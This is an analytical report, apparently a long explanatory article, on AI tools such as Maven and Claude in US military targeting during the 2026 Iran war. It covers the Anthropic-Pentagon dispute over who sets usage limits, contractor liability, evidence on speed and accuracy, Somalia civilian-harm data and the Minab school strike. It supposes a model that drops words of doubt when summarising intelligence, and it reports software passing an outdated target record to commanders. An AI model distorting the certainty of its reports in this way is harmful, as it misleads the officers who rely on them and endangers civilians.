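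Amodei was criticizing a rival, and the value of such a layer depends on who controls it. If OpenAI can adjust the software that blocks certain requests, it has more practical power over the military's use of its model than Anthropic ever had, but if the Pentagon controls the software, OpenAI can rely only on its contract.

Michael now says that relying on one model was a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. Commanders seem to have reached the same view early. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that combatant commanders and generals were calling small AI companies by April. Having several models available makes a command less vulnerable if one supplier leaves or falls behind, but the command still depends on Palantir for the platform.

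### Who should set the limits?

The government's argument is about democratic control. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department said that operational control of the military belongs to the President and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Neither voters nor the president can remove Amodei, whereas voters can remove a president and a president can remove a commander. In the America First Policy Institute's statement *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) adds that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military when it reserves control over lawful uses of an essential tool.

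Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, it was a bad proposal, because an officer with ten minutes to stop a missile attack should not have to telephone a supplier. Lin's order found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions.

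The developer's argument is partly that Anthropic trains and tests Claude, so it may know about failures that a commander has never seen. The word "lawful" also rules out less than it seems to. Senator Mark Kelly told defense officials in March that Congress had set no clear statutory framework for AI in lethal operations, NOTUS reported. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but it is the Pentagon's own policy, so a supplier that accepts "any lawful use" accepts limits that its customer can partly rewrite.

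The two sides agree on more than their public statements suggest. Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business. They disagree about whether a company may sell with conditions, and what the government may do to one that insists on them.

Suppose that during an air campaign, a supplier learns that one unit has let its model direct armed drones without human approval. The supplier considers this unsafe and withdraws the model from every command. Analysts at another headquarters, who have been using the same model to search reports for signs of civilians near planned targets, lose it overnight while the strikes continue. This case favors the government. Even if the supplier is right about the drones, it may put civilians at risk elsewhere because it can't see how most of its users rely on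 the model.

Anthropic could not have withdrawn Claude so abruptly, because it had no access to the deployed model. It could have refused to supply the next version or gone to court. Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Hegseth told the company to keep providing its services for up to six months. On those terms, a full withdrawal could have taken longer than the 38 days of strikes on Iran. A company that hosts its own software, or updates it continually, could change a tool much faster.

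Now suppose the supplier discovers that its newest model often drops words of doubt, such as "possibly", when it summarizes intelligence. A commander who has the authority to approve strikes but doesn't know about the fault may approve the wrong one. The supplier's knowledge matters more in this case, but it can prevent the harm without a veto if it warns the commands quickly, so that staff can stop using the model for targets and keep it for routine work.

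The Pentagon and its suppliers could settle most of this before a war. A contract could require the supplier to report serious faults immediately and give months of notice before withdrawing. It could also list prohibited uses clearly enough that no one needs to call for an interpretation. Hegseth's clause permits the first two provisions but not a ban on lawful uses.

### Can victims sue the supplier?

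Someone injured by a faulty product can normally sue its maker, but US courts give military contractors strong protection. The best-known is the government contractor defense, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine pilot had drowned after his helicopter crashed into the sea, and his father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed. The Court held that a contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if it can show three things:

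1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

This test fits a helicopter better than a language model. The Pentagon might specify how Maven displays a target, but nobody writes a precise specification for every summary that ChatGPT might produce. A developer that sells the military roughly the same model it sells everyone else may therefore struggle to meet the first condition. Under the third condition, a supplier that told the Pentagon its model was unreliable for a certain use would be in a better position than one that kept quiet, even if both sold the model without restrictions.

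For a strike in wartime, a second protection probably matters more. Federal law preserves the government's immunity for the military's combatant activities in time of war, and in *Koohi v. United States* (1992) a federal appeals court held that this also blocked claims against contractors. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, a cruiser with the Aegis combat system, had mistaken an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing 290 people. Relatives and others sued the United States and companies involved in building Aegis. The court dismissed their claims, applying the rule even though Congress had not declared war. Families of people killed in an AI-assisted strike on Iran would face a very similar obstacle.

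The D.C. Circuit extended this protection in *Saleh v. Titan* (2009) to contractors whose staff the military had integrated into combat activities under its command. That could help a company whose engineers work inside a headquarters. Contractors have less protection when they depart from what the military authorized. In 2024 a Virginia jury awarded $42 million to three Iraqis who had sued the contractor CACI over abuse at Abu Ghraib prison, a verdict the company appealed. Their case concerned torture, which is very different from an error in a ranking algorithm. A supplier can also be liable to the government, for example if it lies about test results to win a contract.

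Palantir has long described itself as a software provider whose customers control their data and decide what to do with it. Customers do make the final decision to strike, but Palantir builds the displays and ranking tools that shape what an officer sees before deciding, so its description does not fully account for responsibility. To prove that a display or ranking tool caused a wrongful strike, a victim's family would need to know what was on the officer's screen, and the government could ask a court to let it withhold that evidence as a state secret.

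## Do the tools make targeting faster, and do they make it more accurate?

Maven almost certainly makes targeting faster, though the published figures are too imprecise to show by how much. It is much less clear whether Maven makes targeting more accurate, because the Pentagon does not appear to have published an error rate for it. Officials often make both claims together, but most of the evidence they offer is about speed.

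### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known figure comes from the 18th Airborne Corps, the Army formation that developed Maven's targeting functions in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco wrote in 2024 that the corps had matched the performance of a renowned targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps did this with about 20 staff, compared with more than 2,000 in the older cell, which handled time-critical targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date this result to 2022 and add that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory worked on the analysis. The corps had improved quickly, since its first test of Maven, in August 2020, did not go especially well.

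The comparison covers how many people each cell needed for similar work. It doesn't define performance, which could mean targets per hour, minutes per target or something else, and it includes no error rate for either cell. Probasco studied how the corps built the system and did not test how well it worked. The evidence came from interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors and from a visit to one development exercise in June 2023. Probasco also left out details of the system because the military was still using it.

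The 2003 cell also worked in a real war, while the Scarlet Dragon exercises began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. Army Times' *Army’s ‘Scarlet Dragon’ uses AI with Navy, Air Force and Marine assets* describes an exercise in which the corps scanned 7,200 square kilometers between Virginia and Georgia for possible targets and ended by dropping two bombs on a range. Lieutenant General Erik Kurilla, who then commanded the corps, said that AI significantly increased the "scale, speed and accuracy" of targeting. But an exercise on an uninhabited bombing range can't show how often staff would mistake a clinic for a warehouse. The count of 20 people presumably also leaves out the engineers at the at least 21 companies that helped develop the system.

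Even so, the difference in staffing is too large to dismiss. If a fair count were 200 people instead of 20, the corps would still have done the work with a tenth of the staff. Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target.

### The pace of the war with Iran

Most of the figures from Operation Epic Fury come from officials who run or use the system. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives the White House's count of targets, and GZERO Media (2026) reports Katrina Manson's figures for Maven's capacity.

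| Claim | Who made it | Missing detail |
|---|---|---|
| US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven | CSIS | The earlier figure and how anyone arrived at it |
| US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days | The White House, on 8 April; Stanley also said "upwards of 13,000" in May | How many of these targets Maven helped to find or rank |
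| Central Command's time to synchronize targeting fell from weeks to hours | Stanley, in May | Which steps "synchronize" covers |
| Targeting timelines fell from days to seconds | Stanley, in the same statement | Where the clock starts and stops |
| Processes that took hours, and sometimes days, can now take seconds | Admiral Cooper, in March | Which processes |
| Maven's capacity rose from about 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day with language models | Manson, in May | What it means to process a target |

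The claims about time probably describe different jobs. Software can rank the aircraft near a target in seconds, but a command may still need hours to agree on a target list, check it and arrange refueling. If the fall from weeks to hours is right, it is the more useful figure because a strike can't happen until staff finish the slowest step.

The number of strikes is a poor measure of what the software contributed. Staff normally prepare the opening targets of a planned campaign long before the first day, and the number that forces can hit also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are ready. Some of the tenfold increase that CSIS reports could come from better preparation or more weapons. Stanley's wording also became more cautious between May, when he told Congress that Maven and the War Data Platform had "enabled" the strikes, and September, when Harper reported him as saying that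 Maven had helped.

Maven's capacity does not seem to have limited the pace of the war. The campaign averaged about 340 targets a day (13,000 over 38 days), which is a third of the first day's total and 7 percent of the 5,000 a day that Manson says the system could process. The limit was more likely the supply of aircraft, munitions and targets worth hitting.

CSIS also cites an anonymous NGA official, who told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. The fivefold gain may be the same claim as the rise from 1,000 to 5,000, so the two shouldn't count as independent evidence. CSIS cites no test of the fivefold or tenfold gain.

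### The missing accuracy figures

The White House called every target in its count a legitimate military one, including at least 1,450 industrial sites, 1,500 air defenses and 2,000 command-and-control sites. Klare notes that The New York Times and other outlets reported the destruction of civilian facilities, and that critics blamed overreliance on AI. Judging between these accounts would require knowing how many strikes hit something other than what the staff thought they were hitting.

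Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes an article in The Intercept, gives figures from Manson's book *Project Maven* for the earliest image-recognition models. According to these figures, the models' detection accuracy was below 30 percent in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 percent. The military began using those models in 2017, so they are a poor guide to the 2026 system. "Detection accuracy" is also ambiguous, because it could mean the share of real objects that a model finds or the share of its detections that are right.

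Newer figures are hard to find. In his May testimony, Stanley said that advanced AI can search large datasets faster, "and often more accurately", than any analyst alone, but he gave no numbers. The Air Force ran three experiments with AI tools in 2025, partly to assess the quality of the AI. Osborn (2026) quotes an official who said that the third, DASH-3, confirmed all of the organizers' hypotheses, with varying levels of improvement. This is encouraging, but the quoted remark doesn't include the number of bad recommendations the AI made.

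The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation (DOT&E) would be the obvious person to publish an independent assessment. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has no entry for Maven among its joint or Army programs, possibly because the Maven Smart System was not yet a program of record in fiscal 2025. The report covers an older command network, the Global Command and Control System. In the introduction, the acting director writes that testers must keep pace with AI and be able to assess how well weapons and sensors that use it perform together.

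Hegseth cut the test office's staff by more than half in May 2025, and 99 programs came off its oversight list, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis from the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. According to Legis1, the Government Accountability Office found that the cuts had limited the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programs on its 2025 list.

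An accurate detection can still lead to a wrongful strike. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Project Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that two of the three men inside died and the third, a farm laborer called Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said they had been driving home from work at an olive press. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, the software correctly found a vehicle, and the mistake was about who was in it.

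### Maven's first years in Somalia

In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) also tried to find out how the early software affected civilians over many strikes. The study, which the British monitoring group Airwars published with The Intercept on 18 November, compares US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven's image-recognition models arrived there. Manson dates their arrival, at Baledogle air base, to December 2017. The software should have been well suited to Somalia, because developers had first trained it on thousands of hours of drone video from there. But the war there attracted less scrutiny. In an interview with Manson, Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, described it as "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan.

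Bot Mutiny gives the study's figures for the two years on either side of that date. The last row of the table follows from the first two.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

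Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher average death toll per strike, which could mean that targeting became less accurate or that the military used larger bombs or struck more crowded places. The share of strikes that reportedly harmed civilians rose from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5, but this could easily be chance because there were only about 9 such strikes in the first period and a little over 30 in the second.

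According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so the data for part of the later period may rest on different methods. The same database puts civilian deaths since 2007 at 91 to 167, counting only declared or likely US actions for which Airwars judged the reporting fair or US forces confirmed the deaths. The study's minimum adds up to 104 in just four years, which suggests that the study includes some weaker reports.

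Africa Command's official count of civilian casualties is too low to compare one period with another. The Intercept (2020) reported that the command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child killed in April 2018, from hundreds of strikes and raids over more than a decade. Yet the command's documents listed seven reports of attacks in the first half of 2019 that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians.

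The strongest rival explanation is a change in the rules. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that this lowered the standard US forces had to meet before a strike from near certainty that it would not harm civilians to reasonable certainty. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

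The timing fits this explanation fairly well. Most of 2017 had passed before the software arrived, and Amnesty's count of strikes rose to at least 35 that year, according to the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian. The count reached at least 47 in 2018. The stricter rule covered about 15 of the 24 months before Maven and none of the 24 months after, so the study partly compares strict rules with loose ones.

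Still, Maven may have contributed to civilian harm. It was meant to find more targets and speed up the work, and the number of strikes rose. But the military has not revealed which strikes Maven helped with, and The Intercept's article acknowledges that this makes AI's role in civilian harm almost impossible to establish. Shabibi's conclusion that there is no evidence AI reduced harm is fair. The figures don't show that it increased harm either, though the headline about rising deaths could suggest that it did. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology was critical to protecting civilians, but the reply that Bot Mutiny quotes contains no data. The study also covers early image-recognition models, which are only one part of what commands use now.

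### More strikes at the same error rate

A tool can be as accurate as the process it replaces and still lead to more wrongful strikes. Suppose staff misidentify 0.5 percent of the targets they strike, an invented figure because nobody has published a real one.

| Strikes | Errors at 0.5 percent | Errors at 0.1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 25 | 5 |
| 13,000 | 65 | 13 |

A command that goes from 1,000 strikes to 5,000 must cut its error rate to a fifth of what it was to avoid making more mistakes. An official could truthfully report that the error rate had halved, even though the number of wrongly struck buildings had risen from 5 to 12 or 13.

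This assumes that faster tools lead to more strikes. If a commander intends to hit every target on a fixed list of 5,000, speed only makes the 25 errors happen sooner, and a shorter war might spare civilians in other ways. But Stanley presents the number of targets struck as an achievement of the software, which suggests the Pentagon expects speed to produce more strikes.

The error rate may also change during a war. A command is likely to begin with targets its analysts have studied for years. Later it has to add places it knows less about, and Manson says the ability to cross-check is eroding as the process speeds up. But staff gain experience during a campaign and may learn which of the software's suggestions to distrust.

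### Could the tools reduce harm?

Staff made terrible mistakes before they had Maven. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the US airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. Probasco describes the manual process as inefficient and prone to error. A person who copies coordinates between systems can get a digit wrong, and an analyst with eight screens can miss a crucial report. Software that combines the reports could prevent some of these errors.

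Defenders also argue that the tools give analysts more time to think. According to CSIS, Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, told an interviewer in March 2026 that before these technologies people spent about 3 percent of their time analyzing data and 97 percent collecting it. In a ten-hour shift, that would leave 18 minutes for analysis. If software halved the collection time, the same analyst would have more than five hours. The analyst could use that time to compare an old outline with a new image, which might catch the kind of outdated intelligence that officials suspect led to the strike on a school in Minab.

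This is the best argument for Maven on accuracy, but it depends on what commanders do with the time they save. They can use it to check each target more carefully, process more targets or manage with fewer people. The 18th Airborne Corps's famous result was a reduction in staff, and in the war with Iran, officials boasted of the number of targets. Neither example shows that analysts spent more time on each target, though some may have.

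The Pentagon could test this in an exercise by giving two teams the same 200 target folders and the same deadline, but letting only one team use Maven. The organizers would plant errors in 40 of the folders, such as a barracks that has become a school, or a clinic with a new gate. They would count how many planted errors each team caught and how many sound targets it wrongly rejected. Repeating the exercise at twice the pace would show how much accuracy falls when staff have to hurry. DOT&E's report also calls for measuring operators' workload, fatigue and frustration, which would help explain the results.

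Real strikes are harder to learn from because errors are probably rare. Analysts would need roughly 9,000 strikes with the software and 9,000 without it to reliably tell an error rate of 0.5 percent from one of 0.25 percent. Deaths are an even noisier measure, since a few attacks can dominate the total. Two US strikes in Yemen in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). The comparison would also require commands to record which Maven functions staff used for each target, and investigators to check a random sample of strikes, including those that nobody had complained about.

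The Pentagon could do part of this work now for Somalia, if it kept adequate records. It could leave out strikes from before the rules changed in March 2017 and divide the rest by whether Maven had helped find the target. It could then compare how often strikes in each group harmed civilians, using Airwars' reports as well as its own.

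## What went wrong in the strike on the school in Minab?

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of Operation Epic Fury, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that answers to Iran's supreme leader. The building had once belonged to the base, and US targeting data apparently still showed it as part of the base.

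The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so nearly everything known about the cause comes from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists. They agree fairly well about the old data but much less about AI's role.

### From naval compound to school

In 2013 the school building and the base shared one compound. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence separated them by 2016. The watchtowers near the building were removed, three public entrances were opened, a sports field was painted on asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The Washington Post (2026) dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016 and notes that an outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. In 2022 new walls also separated a building that is now a medical clinic from its neighbors. Nobody has established exactly when the school opened.

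The school also had a website, and archived copies show that the school lay next to the IRGC compound, according to Al-Monitor (2026). But Admiral Cooper of Central Command told Congress in May that "the school itself is located on an active IRGC cruise missile base," and called the case more complex than the average strike. The base may well have been active, and US forces had an obvious reason to attack it, but that doesn't explain why they hit a building that had had its own fence and gates for about ten years.

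### The attack and the death toll

Airwars (2026) has compiled the most detailed public record of the attack. Boys studied on the ground floor of the Shajareh Tayyebeh school and girls on the floor above, though news reports often call it a girls' school. When the war began that morning, the school announced it was closing and teachers called parents to collect their children. Many parents said they had half an hour or less before the missiles struck.

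Fooziyeh Zakeri, a teacher who survived, was in the yard with her preschoolers at about 11:16 when the first missile hit the school steps. She said a second hit the building less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said that after the first explosion the principal moved a group of pupils to the prayer room and called their parents, and that the second missile then hit that area. The principal could hardly have done this in under a minute, so the gap may have been longer. A spokesman for Iran's education ministry said there were three strikes.

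The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. According to The New York Times, the United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawk cruise missiles, and a verified video shows one hitting the base beside the school. On 7 March President Trump told reporters that Iran was responsible, but by 11 March a preliminary military investigation had concluded that a US Tomahawk hit the school because of a targeting mistake.

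Published death tolls range from 156 to 182. The highest comes from Iranian state media, whose figures Cohen repeated in a July article for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

| Who gave the figure | Deaths | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials, as The New York Times reported on 11 March | At least 175 | Most |
| Iranian state media, as Cohen reported in July | 182 | 168 |
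| The Minab county prosecutor, on 9 April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, in its October update | At least 157 | 123 |

Early counts were unreliable because rescuers could not at first identify about 40 percent of the bodies, and many identifications required DNA tests. After further investigation, the prosecutor lowered the official total from 168 to 156. The revised total included 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician from the clinic next door and a six-month-old fetus. The lower figure is more credible because a government that wanted to exaggerate would have had little reason to reduce its count. The figure of 168 children is probably a mistake for the earlier total of 168 dead.

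Airwars identified all 157 people in its minimum count by name, so its figure is the best available. It also recorded at least 95 wounded.

### How an old record became a target

The first failure was in the Defense Intelligence Agency's (DIA) data. People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times that when the agency's data reached Central Command, it labeled the school building as a military target. Officers there used that data to create the strike coordinates. Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the agency, which had paid more attention to Iran's missiles and to China and North Korea. When the article appeared, investigators still did not know whether the DIA had newer information it had failed to pass on.

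An intelligence analyst seems to have noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The tool had no link to the official Modernized Integrated Database. Analysts reviewed the building several more times, but nobody updated the database. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, later asked Hegseth in a letter why the school had stayed on the target list for years after this warning.

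The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its intended replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), is years late, and the Government Accountability Office had pointed out long-standing problems by 2020. According to the Los Angeles Times, at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. An analyst could therefore record correct information without it affecting the target list.

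Commanders had another warning shortly before the war. On 7 July, CNN reported, citing three sources, that both databases carried alerts about old intelligence on Iran. 袁 (2026) describes that report in detail for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*. The alerts made clear that staff had to update information on Iranian targets before using it. Senior commanders approved the targets anyway, and Cohen writes that two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason.

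According to the same sources, Pentagon leaders pushed officers to supply targets quickly as the war approached and for weeks after it began. They said analysts had time to update only the higher-level targets, such as missile launchers and aircraft that could directly threaten US forces. Many lower-level targets went forward with old information, which for some, including the school, was about ten years old. Common Dreams adds that commanders received messages that the targets "needed to be re-vetted". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes the alerts as part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. These accounts all come from the same CNN report, so they do not corroborate one another.

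The planners' images were also old. Senator Gillibrand's office, citing press reports, said they had not been updated for several years and did not show a school. According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that they were seven years old. If so, they date from about 2019, when the fence, entrances and play area had been there for at least two years, so their age cannot fully explain the mistake. Either the planners used older images than reported, or their images showed the school and they did not recognize it.

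The second possibility fits the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), in which former military officials said that officials had missed subtle changes in the satellite images. A reviewer who did not compare new photographs with old ones would have had little reason to doubt the label. Someone who has already read "naval facility" may take even a clearly visible painted sports field for a place where sailors exercise. More recent images existed, including one CNN found from December 2025 in which many people were apparently playing in the schoolyard.

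Too few people may have been available to review the target. NPR (2026) reported that Hegseth had cut by 90 percent the teams that help commanders avoid civilian harm, whose work included suggesting schools for no-strike lists. The shortage of targeting specialists predates those cuts. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the founding director of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that the specialty had withered during two decades of counterterrorism and that he could barely find people for these jobs in 2017. Staffing is the hardest of the reported failures to connect to this building, because no public account identifies a person who would have reviewed it but was no longer in the job.

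It is also unclear whether Central Command asked outside agencies for the optional vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip this step for the first day of a campaign. If Central Command did ask, several agencies looked at the site and also missed the school.

### Did AI play a part?

In March, officials mostly blamed a common wartime human error and thought new technology was unlikely to be responsible, The New York Times reported. Investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing software caused the mistake.

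Albergotti reached a similar conclusion a week later. His sources said the base would have been a deliberate target, on a list that Central Command had compiled over decades, whereas the military mainly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Human reviewers would have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for image-recognition software to compare old and new pictures in detail, but nobody has said whether they did.

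Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than human analysts. Even a simple internet search could have revealed the school, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Software could have found the school if someone had told it to look for schools. But Maven was in use that day, and nobody has reported that it raised a warning about this building. A language model asked to summarize a file on a naval facility will most likely describe the site as a naval facility.

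Later reports described a larger role for the software. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In November, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), published in Newsweek, said that media reports citing US officials had attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Neither article explains what the software did with this site. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision. He left the military in 2011, so this is an informed opinion rather than a first-hand account.

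These accounts conflict less than they appear to, because "recommended" could describe quite different events:

- Maven's image-recognition models might have picked out the building and proposed it as a new target. This is unlikely, because the DIA's data already labeled the building as a military target.
- Maven might have taken the existing record from the database and put it on a list of suggested targets. In that case the original error was human, and the software passed it on.
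- Planners might have chosen the site already, and Maven might only have ranked it or matched it to a missile.

The second explanation seems the most likely, since it fits both the March accounts and the later ones. If it is correct, "overreliance" would mean that officers assumed a target on Maven's list had passed a check that nobody had carried out.

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon and the State Department on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties had often come from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI can speed up such errors if it simply copies what the military already does. Lawfare, which publishes analysis of national security law, attributes the strike mainly to bad data but also warns that AI spreads the results of bad data faster and more widely.

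It is even less clear whether Claude played any part in the strike on the school. The New York Times reported that Claude did not create targets directly but worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran. Amnesty criticized him for shifting the blame to the military. His claim is plausible, since Anthropic could not see the military's requests.

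The Pentagon could probably settle much of this dispute from its own records. If Maven kept adequate logs, they would show when the site entered the system, which database it came from, how the software ranked it and whether anyone opened a recent image of it before approving it as a target.

### An inquiry without a published result

Within a week of the strike, the military had finished the first two stages of its battle damage assessment, which determine whether a strike hit and damaged its intended target. The results indicated that the United States was responsible, according to Cohen. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit.

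In March the Pentagon gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command, whom it has not named. The general submitted findings in April to Central Command, whose own decisions were under investigation, and the report stayed there. Choosing an outsider protected the inquiry while the general was gathering evidence, but it gave much less protection once Central Command controlled the report.

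In May, Cooper told Congress that the inquiry was nearly finished. Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, complained that the Pentagon had accepted initial responsibility for earlier mistakes before it finished investigating them, but had not done so this time, even after 80 days. Cooper would say only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

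On 13 July, 25 senators wrote to Hegseth and Cooper asking for the complete report within a week, along with a public version and a plan to prevent a repeat (Senator Schiff's office, 2026). Kaine wrote again on 24 July to ask where the report was in the review process and who still had to sign off on it. Around this time, Trump told Fox News that the use of old intelligence was "possible", but also said, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report."

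The Pentagon did not need to understand all the failures behind the strike to acknowledge that an American missile had hit the school. A US official told Cohen that the further delay was necessary because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. That explanation has some merit, because a full account would have to cover the DIA, Central Command and the NGA, whose work investigators were also examining.

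As of early July, nobody had also ordered the third stage of damage assessment, in which DIA analysts go through all the relevant images and other intelligence. The agency almost always does this after a noteworthy strike. One of Cohen's sources blamed "damage control". In 2025, the DIA's assessment of US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, and the agency's director later lost his job.

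The US official gave a different reason, saying that an independent investigation had to replace the usual review. This is a reasonable concern, because the DIA had supplied the faulty data and would have been examining its own work. But the sources said that both could have proceeded together, and that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what the investigators learned in interviews. Commanders were still choosing targets in Iran and could have used that information to avoid repeating the mistake.

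On 26 November O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had not released its findings, and it does not appear to have done so by early December. Meanwhile, a UN mission has reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

### What Central Command changed

Central Command began to fix the problem without publicly explaining what it was. By September, it had tightened its rules for reviewing and updating planned targets before a strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting. It had also added more public information to the process to give analysts a better picture of civilian activity around a target.

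Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir also made dozens of changes to the software. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts determine whether a building is in military or civilian use. For the Minab site, such a tool might have compared the word "naval" in the record with the school's website and the playground in the image, and flagged the mismatch for a person to review.

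Maven cannot correct the official databases. If an analyst agrees that a site has become a school, someone has to change the record by hand, or another headquarters may later use the same wrong entry. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself. Some defense officials and outside experts still worry that wrong intelligence could lead to another deadly error.

Like the old warnings, the new ones can be ignored. According to CNN, database alerts had already warned staff that the intelligence needed updating, but commanders went ahead. An alert that gives a more specific reason to stop should be harder to ignore, especially if a named officer has to record why a flagged target is safe to strike before it can go forward. It is not publicly known whether the new procedures require this.

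Lewis told O'Connor that militaries do not get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them. The changes to Maven suggest he is right, since Palantir and the Maven office added such features within about seven months once there was demand for them.

### Which check would have stopped it?

Several checks could have kept the school off the target list, and they belonged to different organizations.

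| Check | Who was responsible | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the record after the analyst's note in 2019 | The DIA, with whoever ran the separate tool | Someone to copy the change into the official database |
| Vetting by outside agencies | Central Command to request it; the agencies to do it | An analyst to ask what each building was used for |
| Acting on the alerts about old intelligence | Central Command | A look at a recent image before approval |
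| Comparing old and new images by software | The staff who set up and used Maven | An instruction to run the comparison, and a person to follow it up |

Correcting the error in 2019 would have been easiest and would have protected the school in every later plan, so the DIA bears much of the responsibility for how long the error lasted. But the agency has to keep records on far more sites than it can review often, and Central Command knew that some of those records would be out of date. The New York Times notes that Central Command's officers are responsible for checking what they receive from intelligence agencies and are expected to use NGA images or data when a DIA record is old.

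The best answer is therefore that the command did not make the check that the alerts called for. The command was responsible for that check, and it was the last one that could reliably have caught the error, because a Tomahawk has no crew to notice children in a yard. The check required no new technology. Someone only had to open a recent image, and the one from December 2025 would probably have been enough.

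It was sensible to put the missile launchers first, because the missiles could have killed American troops, but checking the other targets was not an impossibly large task. Central Command's defenders could reply that this is easy to say afterwards, since the alerts covered many targets and did not mention a school. But if a basic check took one hour per target, 25 analysts could have covered all 1,000 of the first day's targets in a 40-hour week. The New York Times reports that the DIA and the NGA have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the combatant commands, and the senators' letter from Senator Schiff's office refers to weeks of planning before the war.

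Even with a correct record, the base next door would have remained a target, and a missile that hit it at 11:16 on a school day could still have injured children. But staff estimating the harm to civilians would have counted the pupils, and could have recommended a smaller weapon or an attack at night. If the staff had run out of time to check, commanders could have left the base off the first day's target list, because its buildings, unlike a missile launcher, could not be moved.

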